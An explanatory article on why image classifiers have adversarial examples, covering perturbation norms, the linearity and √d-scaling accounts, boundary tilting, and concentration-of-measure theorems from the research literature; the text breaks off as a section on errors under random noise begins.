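# Why adversarial examples arise in high-dimensional models trained on limited data, and why they are easy to find

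## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly, so that the model's answer becomes wrong while the correct answer stays the same. The best-studied cases are photographs. An image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, labels a photograph correctly and then mislabels an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. The attacker computes the alteration by working out which small adjustments to the pixels move the model's answer away from the correct one. Speech recognisers, text classifiers and malware detectors have the same weakness. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to explain why models that do well on ordinary inputs make errors on inputs so similar to them, and why those errors are so easy to find.

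The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the photograph's colour values by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. The pattern of changes looks like coloured static. Given that pattern alone, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so even the network did not classify it as a gibbon.

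Goodfellow and colleagues also argue, without appealing to human eyesight, that a classifier should ignore changes this small. An 8-bit image file discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so two inputs that differ by less than that could be recordings of the same scene, and a classifier has no good reason to classify them differently.

### The first report in deep networks

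Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the phenomenon in deep neural networks and gave it its name. (A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple units, and training sets the numerical parameters, or weights, that connect them.) Their search began with an image x and a wrong label of their choosing. They looked for the shortest change r for which the network gave x + r the wrong label, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving that problem exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise

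c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label).

The loss is a number that falls as the network gives the wrong label a higher probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. They altered randomly chosen, correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, classified them as ostriches. The average change per pixel over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

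The result was strange because the networks were otherwise accurate. One small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misread only 1.54% of digits it had never seen. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made it misread every digit in its training set, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same digits. Even with noise of size 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, its accuracy was 51%. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the wrong answers sit in pockets so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They said they did not know how common the pockets were. The same altered image often fooled a second network trained separately, so a quirk of one training run was an unlikely explanation.

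Researchers found adversarial examples in linear spam filters before they found them in deep networks. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek showed in 2004 that these filters have adversarial examples. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues independently developed an optimisation attack on classifiers that separate malicious inputs from benign ones (NIST, 2025).

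### Images as points, classifiers as divisions of space

Most explanations of adversarial examples are geometric. An image is a list of numbers, with one number per pixel if the image is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is called the input dimension. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a d-dimensional cube. The formulas for distances and straight lines are the same in d dimensions as in three.

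A classifier assigns a class to every point of the cube, including the overwhelming majority that look like static. This divides the cube into regions, one for each class, and the surface where the class changes is the decision boundary. An adversarial example is a point close to an ordinary, correctly classified image but on the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker can move in whichever direction reaches the boundary soonest, and that distance can be tiny even when the boundary is far away in nearly every other direction. The MNIST figures are consistent with this, since the network withstood large random steps but failed on small chosen ones.

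Training supplies correct answers at only n points, the training examples. Three image collections recur throughout the literature.

| Collection | One input | d | Training examples n | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 60,000 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 | 16 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 224 × 224, colour (usual crop) | 150,528 | about 1.28 million | 8.5 |

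ImageNet has over twenty times as many training images as MNIST, but only about a ninth as many per dimension. Even MNIST's 77 images per dimension are very few, because the volume to cover grows exponentially with d. If each MNIST pixel could only be black or white, there would still be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. That count exaggerates the difficulty of recognising digits, since real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways (their intrinsic dimension is low) and occupy a tiny part of the cube. However, an attacker can move anywhere in the cube, including places where no real digit would fall.

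### Measuring a small change

Researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and say which norm they measure it in. For a change δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d the two usual norms are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) and ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can alter every coordinate as long as none moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 for the panda image, while Szegedy and colleagues tried to minimise the ℓ2 length.

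The two measures drift apart as d grows. If every coordinate changes by exactly ε, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

A common ℓ∞ limit on changes to colour photographs is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value in an image by this amount produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.88 in MNIST's 784 dimensions, 1.74 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and 12.2 for ImageNet. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 has length 1, so a faint change spread over a whole ImageNet picture is as long as changing about 148 colour values from one extreme to the other.

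*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same scaling by fixing the mean squared change per coordinate, γ = ‖δ‖₂²/d, so the perturbation δ has length √(γd). Szegedy and colleagues report the per-pixel distortion, √γ, and their value of 0.065 on MNIST corresponds to a length of about 1.8.

So a claim such as "adversarial examples get closer as images get larger" means little without a stated norm. As d rises, a fixed ℓ2 budget allows a smaller average change per pixel, while a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per pixel and therefore a step of greater ℓ2 length. The cube's diagonal, from all black to all white, also gets longer. Its length is √d, so a change of 8/255 in every coordinate covers about 3% of the diagonal in any dimension.

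Neither norm measures what people see. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is plainly visible. They argued that this was acceptable because an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and because people can still read the altered digits easily, so the correct answer stays the same.

### Standard and robust accuracy

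Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the correct answer c(x). Robust accuracy, for a given budget ε, is the share for which f(x′) = c(x) at every point x′ within ε of x. The gap between them can be very large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, a kind of neural network then among the best on MNIST, that misclassified 0.94% of the test digits. Under an attack that needs very little computation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the same kind of network misclassified 89.4%.

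So its robust accuracy was at most 10.6%. Nobody can check every x′ within the budget, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. When the attack succeeds, it has found an adversarial example, but when it fails, one may still exist. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that the formal definitions require only that a suitable x′ exists, and that finding it might be computationally infeasible. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

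Developers of defences repeatedly published high robust accuracy figures that later attacks lowered. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 existing defences with attacks adapted to them. Establishing a lower limit on robust accuracy requires a mathematical guarantee that no x′ within the budget changes the model's answer, which some methods can provide for some models.

### Three definitions

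Diochnos and colleagues found three different conditions in the literature for when "the model's answer becomes wrong." They differ in what the answer f(x′) has to disagree with.

| Name | Condition on the altered input x′ | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's answer differs from its earlier answer | Yes |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the model misclassifies the altered input | No |
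| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original's true label | Yes |

Suppose that a small change never alters the correct answer, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption truth proximity. It makes the error region and corrupted instance conditions equivalent. If the model also classified the original input correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), the prediction change condition is equivalent to them too. An input x′ with f(x) = c(x) = c(x′) ≠ f(x′) satisfies all three conditions, and this is what people usually mean by an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that both assumptions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, which is why experimenters working with photographs can mostly ignore the differences between the three conditions.

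The choice of definition matters near the border between classes. Suppose a scrawled 1 looks so much like a 7 that one small stroke turns it into a 7. A perfect classifier would change its answer from 1 to 7. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as a successful attack, but the error-region definition does not, because the new answer is correct.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, so that a model is very robust when judged by prediction change but fragile when judged by error region. Diochnos and colleagues show this with simple logical rules on strings of random bits. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when two particular bits are both on, but a model has learned to answer "yes" only when those two and 98 others are all on. On a random input about half of the 100 bits are off, and by their formula an attacker must flip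 50 bits on average to change the model's prediction. Yet every input is at most three flips from one that the model gets wrong. Switching on the two bits that matter makes the correct answer "yes", while the model almost always still answers "no".

Which classifiers a theorem about unavoidable adversarial examples covers depends on the definition it uses. A proof that uses the error region applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes. One based on prediction change can also cover a perfect classifier, but the correct answer may itself change at the nearby points the proof guarantees.

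### Gradients, adversarial training and access

Most modern classifiers are differentiable: their loss, the number that measures how badly the answer fits the correct label, varies smoothly or nearly so as the input varies. The input gradient is the list of d rates g₁, …, g_d at which the loss changes as each coordinate changes. For a small step δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

If the loss changes with pixel i at a rate gᵢ of 0.3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. If gᵢ is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel instead. Backpropagation, which training already uses to work out how each weight affects the loss, computes this rate for all d pixels in a single backward pass. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did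 this to the panda with their fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient.

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the current examples to raise the loss as much as the perturbation limit allows, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. The perturbations have to be recomputed continually because the weights keep changing. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits, its error rate under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under that attack. A stronger attack might do more damage to the adversarially trained network, since the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training.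 On the examples it misclassified, that network was still 81.4% confident on average. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean examples.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. Researchers classify attacks as white-box, black-box or gray-box according to what the attacker knows, and NIST's taxonomy gives standard definitions of these terms. The final edition of March 2025 defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For evasion attacks, it specifies the model's architecture and parameters, which the attacker needs to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may have query access, which means they can send the model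 inputs and see its answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on attacks on AI agents and still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

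White-box access is a strong assumption. The main reason for making it, given by NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. People who use a model through a company's online service usually have black-box access. Some services return a confidence score with each answer and others return only the label, so how much a user can learn from one query varies.

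## How many tiny changes add up in a high-dimensional input

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a score,

w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d,

and chooses between two classes according to whether the score lies above or below a threshold. It is the easiest model to attack, because the gradient of its score is simply the list of weights, the same at every input. To raise the score as far as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, the attacker adds ε to every coordinate with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every coordinate with a negative one. All d terms then push the same way:

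w·(x + δ) = w·x + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. If the weights have average size a, the score moves by εad. The budget ε stays the same as the input gets larger, but the number of terms grows with d, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect and compared it to "accidental steganography", steganography being the hiding of a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, however faint, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns. Random noise has little effect because about half of its terms raise the score and the other half lower it.

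Their evidence began with logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability. A model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST misclassified 1.6% of the digits before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, misclassified 99.9% of attacked digits, more than the deeper maxout network did. So a model can have this weakness without being deep. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have it too because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

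### Why the effect grows as √d

The product εad grows in proportion to d only if the average weight stays the same size, but *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that typical weights shrink as 1/√d. Engineers usually start training from random weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that a unit's output has about the same size however many inputs it has. The sum of d absolute weights, each about 1/√d, is then about d/√d = √d.

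Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Their average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.8/√d, so the aligned attack moves the score by about 0.8ε√d. With random signs instead, the change typically moves the score by ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²), which is about ε because the squared weights add up to about 1. For ε = 8/255, this gives the following figures.

| Input | d | Score change, aligned signs | Typical score change, random signs |
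|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 9.7 | 0.03 |

A clean image's score is typically about as large as the root mean square of its pixel values, which is about 0.6 if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This size does not depend on d. The aligned change is therefore somewhat larger than the clean score on a CIFAR-10 image and about sixteen times larger on an ImageNet image. The attacker's advantage over random noise, 0.8√d, rises from 44-fold on CIFAR-10 to 310-fold on ImageNet.

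This growth depends on holding the change per pixel fixed. The weight vector in the example has an ℓ2 length of about 1, so a step of length L straight along it moves the score by about L, whatever the input's dimension. A larger input therefore doesn't help an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget. If the budget grows as ε√d, the change in score again grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale their budgets this way, and their law then holds for every ℓp norm.

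### From one unit to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same law holds for a wide class of deep networks before training. The networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The theorem has these assumptions:

- A ReLU follows every unit after the input layer and zeroes half of what it receives, independently of the weights.
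- The units form layers, and no path from the input to the output crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean 0 and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its unit. This is He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- The paths from any one pixel to an output pass through units with the same numbers of inputs as the paths from any other pixel. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, satisfy it except near the edges.

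Under these assumptions, the derivative of each output with respect to each pixel has typical size 1/√d. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient and the rise in loss that a small ℓ∞ attack can cause therefore both grow as √d, regardless of the number of layers or their widths.

The proof writes the rate at which an output changes with one pixel as a sum over all active paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the cross terms vanish. In each remaining term, a unit with k inputs contributes a factor of 1/k, which is the variance of its weight, 2/k, times the 1/2 chance that its ReLU is active. In a fully connected network, the number of paths equals the product of the hidden layers' sizes, which cancels every factor except the 1/d from the first hidden layer. The average squared rate is therefore 1/d.

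The theorem does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer in many modern networks. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception to the law. It gives each of k inputs a weight of 1/k, much smaller than the usual 1/√k, which shrinks the gradient. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, but less robust than the theory predicted. Training had raised the gradients of the average-pooling networks to about ten times their initial size.

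### Enlarged photographs

Training changes the weights and makes them depend on one another, so whether the law still holds after training has to be tested by experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. This raised d from 3,072 to 196,608 and √d eightfold without adding information. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with several strengths of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and the filters were spread out on larger images so that each covered a similar part of the picture. They then attacked the networks with repeated small gradient steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one 8-bit brightness step.

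On test images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability, the share of images whose class the attack could change, rose with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth, and almost eliminated it at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. For a given clean accuracy, adversarial training could reach the same vulnerability at every image size, as would be expected if the images were first shrunk back to 32 pixels.

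Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels lack, so the researchers repeated the test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, starting at 256 pixels a side and shrinking them. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. This time, however, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so reducing resolution is a poor defence.

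Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that after about 50 passes through the training data, gradients on the training images kept shrinking and stopped depending on d, even without adversarial training, while gradients on test images grew and still scaled as √d. They suggest that away from the training points a network tends to return to the large gradients it had at initialisation. If so, the shortage of training data matters as well as the number of dimensions. Their formula for the gradient also offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap, which is that networks are usually more certain about images they have trained on. The loss gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability the network gives it, so the gradient shrinks when the network is nearly certain of the correct class, however steeply the underlying scores change with the input.

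Enlarging images changes the network's task as well as d. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) kept the image size and the network fixed and varied how many coordinates the attacker could change. If the score is roughly linear, an attacker who can alter a randomly chosen share s of the coordinates should get about εs‖w‖₁, a share s of the full effect. Changing half the coordinates by 2ε should then work as well as changing all of them by ε. In attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rates for different shares fell on almost the same curve when plotted against εs. With an ℓ2 budget, the linear model predicts that the effect scales with ε√s instead, and the curves coincided when plotted against that too. This is good evidence that small changes add up in a trained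 network much as they do in a linear one.

A ReLU network is not linear over the distances an attack covers. Its output is made of many flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version usually lie on different pieces, with more creases in the attack direction than in random ones. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which a single piece contains both images, although the paper concludes that it falsifies the linear explanation as a whole. A path can cross many creases while its slope changes little overall, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size closely predicted vulnerability, even to attacks that take many steps. The linear approximation is still rough, since on the largest CIFAR-10 images, gradients at the original points were on average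 only half as large as gradients nearby.

The fit to √d varies a good deal among other trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on real photographs and AI-generated images shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. √d grows 6.25-fold over that range, so the law predicts a 39-fold fall in γ, the mean squared change per coordinate that an attack needs. For the most robust network at each size, the γ needed to fool 90% of correctly classified images fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on identifying which AI generator made an image. Among undefended networks on those two tasks, the fall ranged from 6.5-fold to over 130-fold. γ fell in every case, as the law predicts, but not always at the predicted rate. On the food photographs, the ℓ2 length of the change needed against the most robust network at each size grew from about 2.0 to 5.2,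 even as the change per pixel shrank. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the networks' architecture. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), found that robustness generally fell as inputs grew, but that very small inputs were also less robust under all but one of its attacks.

### A boundary tilted along flat directions

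Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument accounts for the growth of w·δ but not of w·x. Enlarging an image adds terms to both. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to d and their ratio stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, interpolating between pixels and adding a little noise. On each size they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attacker needed a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing by √d gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the change per pixel was almost the same even though d was 51 times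 larger.

They also built a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the decision boundary required turning its right half mid-grey, and a person could not classify that image either. So 10,000 dimensions and a linear model are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

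Adversarial examples can also arise in low dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, described a two-dimensional space in which all the images lie along a line. Any boundary that crosses this line at a point between the two classes separates them perfectly, whatever its angle. If it crosses at a right angle, most images are far from it, but if it runs almost parallel to the line, every image is close to it. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, concluded that high dimension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial examples.

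In their alternative explanation, the boundary separates the data well but tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. The reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Let D be the distance between the two average images and θ the angle between this classifier's weight vector and that of the trained one. With equal numbers of images in each class, the average distance from the training images to the trained boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

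½D cos θ.

As θ approaches 90°, this distance goes to zero, but the tilt may barely change ordinary test accuracy. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data whose spread in the tilting direction is a thousandth of its spread in the other relevant direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data, while cos θ falls by a factor of more than six.

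They attributed the tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training set. When they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, an SVM allowed to make some training errors tilted by only 3°. An SVM forced to classify every training image correctly tilted by 87°, and faint, static-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet fooled it. On MNIST they controlled the tilt with regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, and found angles from about 4° with a strong penalty to 83° with a weak one. Test error was lowest between these extremes.

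The remedy failed, however, when Tanay and Griffin applied PCA whitening before training, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction. With the regularisation that performed best, the SVM misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer. They offered overfitting only as a hypothesis about adversarial examples in deep networks, and said that nobody yet knew how to regularise such networks effectively.

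### Testing the tilt on the enlarged photographs

The CIFAR-10 results contradict the claim that enlarging an image makes no difference, at least for ordinarily trained networks, but they agree well with boundary tilting. In a photograph enlarged to 256 pixels a side, each original colour value fills 64 coordinates. The enlarged pictures can therefore vary in only 3,072 of 196,608 independent directions, and they don't vary at all in the other 193,536.

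Training a linear classifier by gradient descent does not change its weights in the flat directions, because every step adds a multiple of some training image to the weights. All 64 copies of a colour value are equal, so their weights move by equal amounts and the random initial differences between those weights remain. On any enlarged photograph, from the training set or the test set, these differences cancel and do not affect accuracy. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by giving the 64 copies different values. If the initial weights have variance 1/d, these differences alone let a change of 8/255 per coordinate move the score by about 11. On the original photographs, the same change could move the score by only 1.4 using the whole random weight vector.

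A much more robust classifier gives the same answers on every enlarged photograph. It can be built by dividing each weight of a classifier for the original pictures equally among the 64 copies of its pixel. This leaves both the scores and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so robustness per pixel is the same as before the enlargement. If the original weight vector has length 1, the divided one has length 1/8, and adding the leftover random initial weights brings the length back to 1. These leftovers tilt the boundary by about 83° and bring it eight times closer, the same factor by which √d has grown, so in this example the √d law and boundary tilting describe the same effect. The extra dimensions supply the flat directions, and the random initial weights in those directions cause the vulnerability. Unlike in the concentration results, which concern every possible classifier, high dimension does not force the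 vulnerability here.

The example also explains why the enlarged MNIST digits behaved differently. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it has no leftover random component, and Tanay and Griffin had regularised theirs enough to keep it close to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The linear example is only a guide to convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across the image, but the effect of adversarial training is consistent with it. Pixel values in an attacked image vary within each block, so training on such images penalises weights that had no effect on clean images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works in general by removing tilt along directions of low variance.

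Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the tilt here, because the leftover weights come from initialisation, not from fitting noisy training images. A penalty on the squared weights would still remove these weights in the linear model, since it shrinks every weight a little at each step and the training images counteract the shrinkage only in the directions in which they vary.

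## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

A robust classifier exists for the enlarged photographs, but ordinary training fails to find it. Several theorems from 2018 concern a worse situation, in which every possible classifier has adversarial examples. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

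A sphere shows the effect most simply. The squares of the coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. Suppose one coordinate is the height above an equator. On an ordinary globe, where d is 3, 55% of the surface is in the southern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. In 500 dimensions, the typical height is only 0.045, and that share rises to about 98.7%. An old result, the isoperimetric inequality, extends this to other shapes. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the least surface within a given distance of it. So any set that covers half the sphere in 500 dimensions, however scattered, has at least 98.7% of the sphere within 0.1 of it.

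Much smaller sets have the same property at a slightly greater distance. If a set E covers 2% of this sphere, then 98.7% of the sphere lies within 0.2 of E. To see why, suppose less than half the sphere lay within 0.1 of E. The remaining points would cover more than half, so 98.7% of the sphere would lie within 0.1 of them. E lies outside that region, so it could cover at most 1.3% of the sphere, not 2%. At least half the sphere therefore lies within 0.1 of E, and 98.7% lies within another 0.1 of that half.

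When the data are spread out over a space in which measure concentrates, a classifier that makes errors on a small share of the data has an error near most points. If the classifier instead gives each class no more than half the space, most points lie near a decision boundary. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved the result about errors for every such space. For instance, if the inputs are strings of d independent symbols and the classifier has a fixed error rate such as 1%, an attacker can make it misclassify almost any string by changing a number of symbols proportional to √d.

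### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. Any boundary between the two spheres gives perfect accuracy. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million distinct points, and it then classified 20 million new points without an error.

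They searched for errors with gradient steps, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step to keep the correct answer the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors after the same training.

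Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a classifier misclassifies a given share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z/√d,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which that share of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.10. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from everything else is a round cap at one pole, but a cap with 1% of the surface already reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. Doubling the distance would mean reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to measure its error rate, its errors were about as far away as the theorem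 permits.

To explain why a network has adversarial examples on this task, then, we only need to explain why it makes any errors. The theorem does not apply to a network that makes none.

### Classes that fill the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without the assumption that the classifier makes errors. Their images lie in the unit cube, and they measure how tightly a class is packed by its peak density U. A class with U = 1 is spread evenly over the whole cube, like random static. A class confined to a fraction v of the cube has a U of at least 1/v. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half the cube, and draw a random image from it. With probability at least

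1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either misclassifies the image or gives a wrong class to some point within an ℓ2 distance of ε. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.)

The proof starts from normally distributed points. Replacing each coordinate of such a point by its percentile gives an evenly distributed point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). Among sets with the same probability under a normal distribution, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grow most slowly when expanded. The images that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube. Expanding this set by ε therefore leaves out at most the share of a normal distribution that lies more than ε√(2π) standard deviations above the mean, which is no more than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only the images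 left out are safe, and since the density of the class never exceeds U, they make up at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so for at least 99.3% of the images in the class, the classifier is either already wrong or can be made wrong by a change of length 1. The root-mean-square change per colour value is then 1/√d. In a 32 × 32 colour image this is 0.018, or 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps. In a 224 × 224 image it is 0.0026, about two-thirds of one step.

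The average can mislead, however. Suppose the images are spread evenly over the cube and belong to one class if a particular colour value is above 0.5 and to another if it is below. A classifier that checks this one value is perfect. An attacker can change its answer only by altering that value. This never requires a change of length more than 0.5, consistent with the theorem, but it also changes the correct answer. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change the answer for only 6.3% of images, whatever the number of dimensions. So the theorem does not guarantee that a faint change to many pixels will fool every classifier. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for the cube is weak under ℓ∞ budgets because of the cube itself, not because their proof is loose.

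*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a limit that applies even when images do not fill the cube. It assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns k random normal numbers into an image, as some neural networks do. Suppose that a step of length t in those numbers changes the image by at most Lt, and that the classifier puts no more than half the images in any one class. Then at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. If the generator preserves the average length of its inputs, a typical image has a length of about √k, so 2L is small compared with the image when the generator is smooth (L is small) and k is large.

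### Errors under random noise

Random noise is spread out in every direction, even though photographs may not be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to link adversarial examples to the more familiar problem that classifiers often misclassify noisy images.

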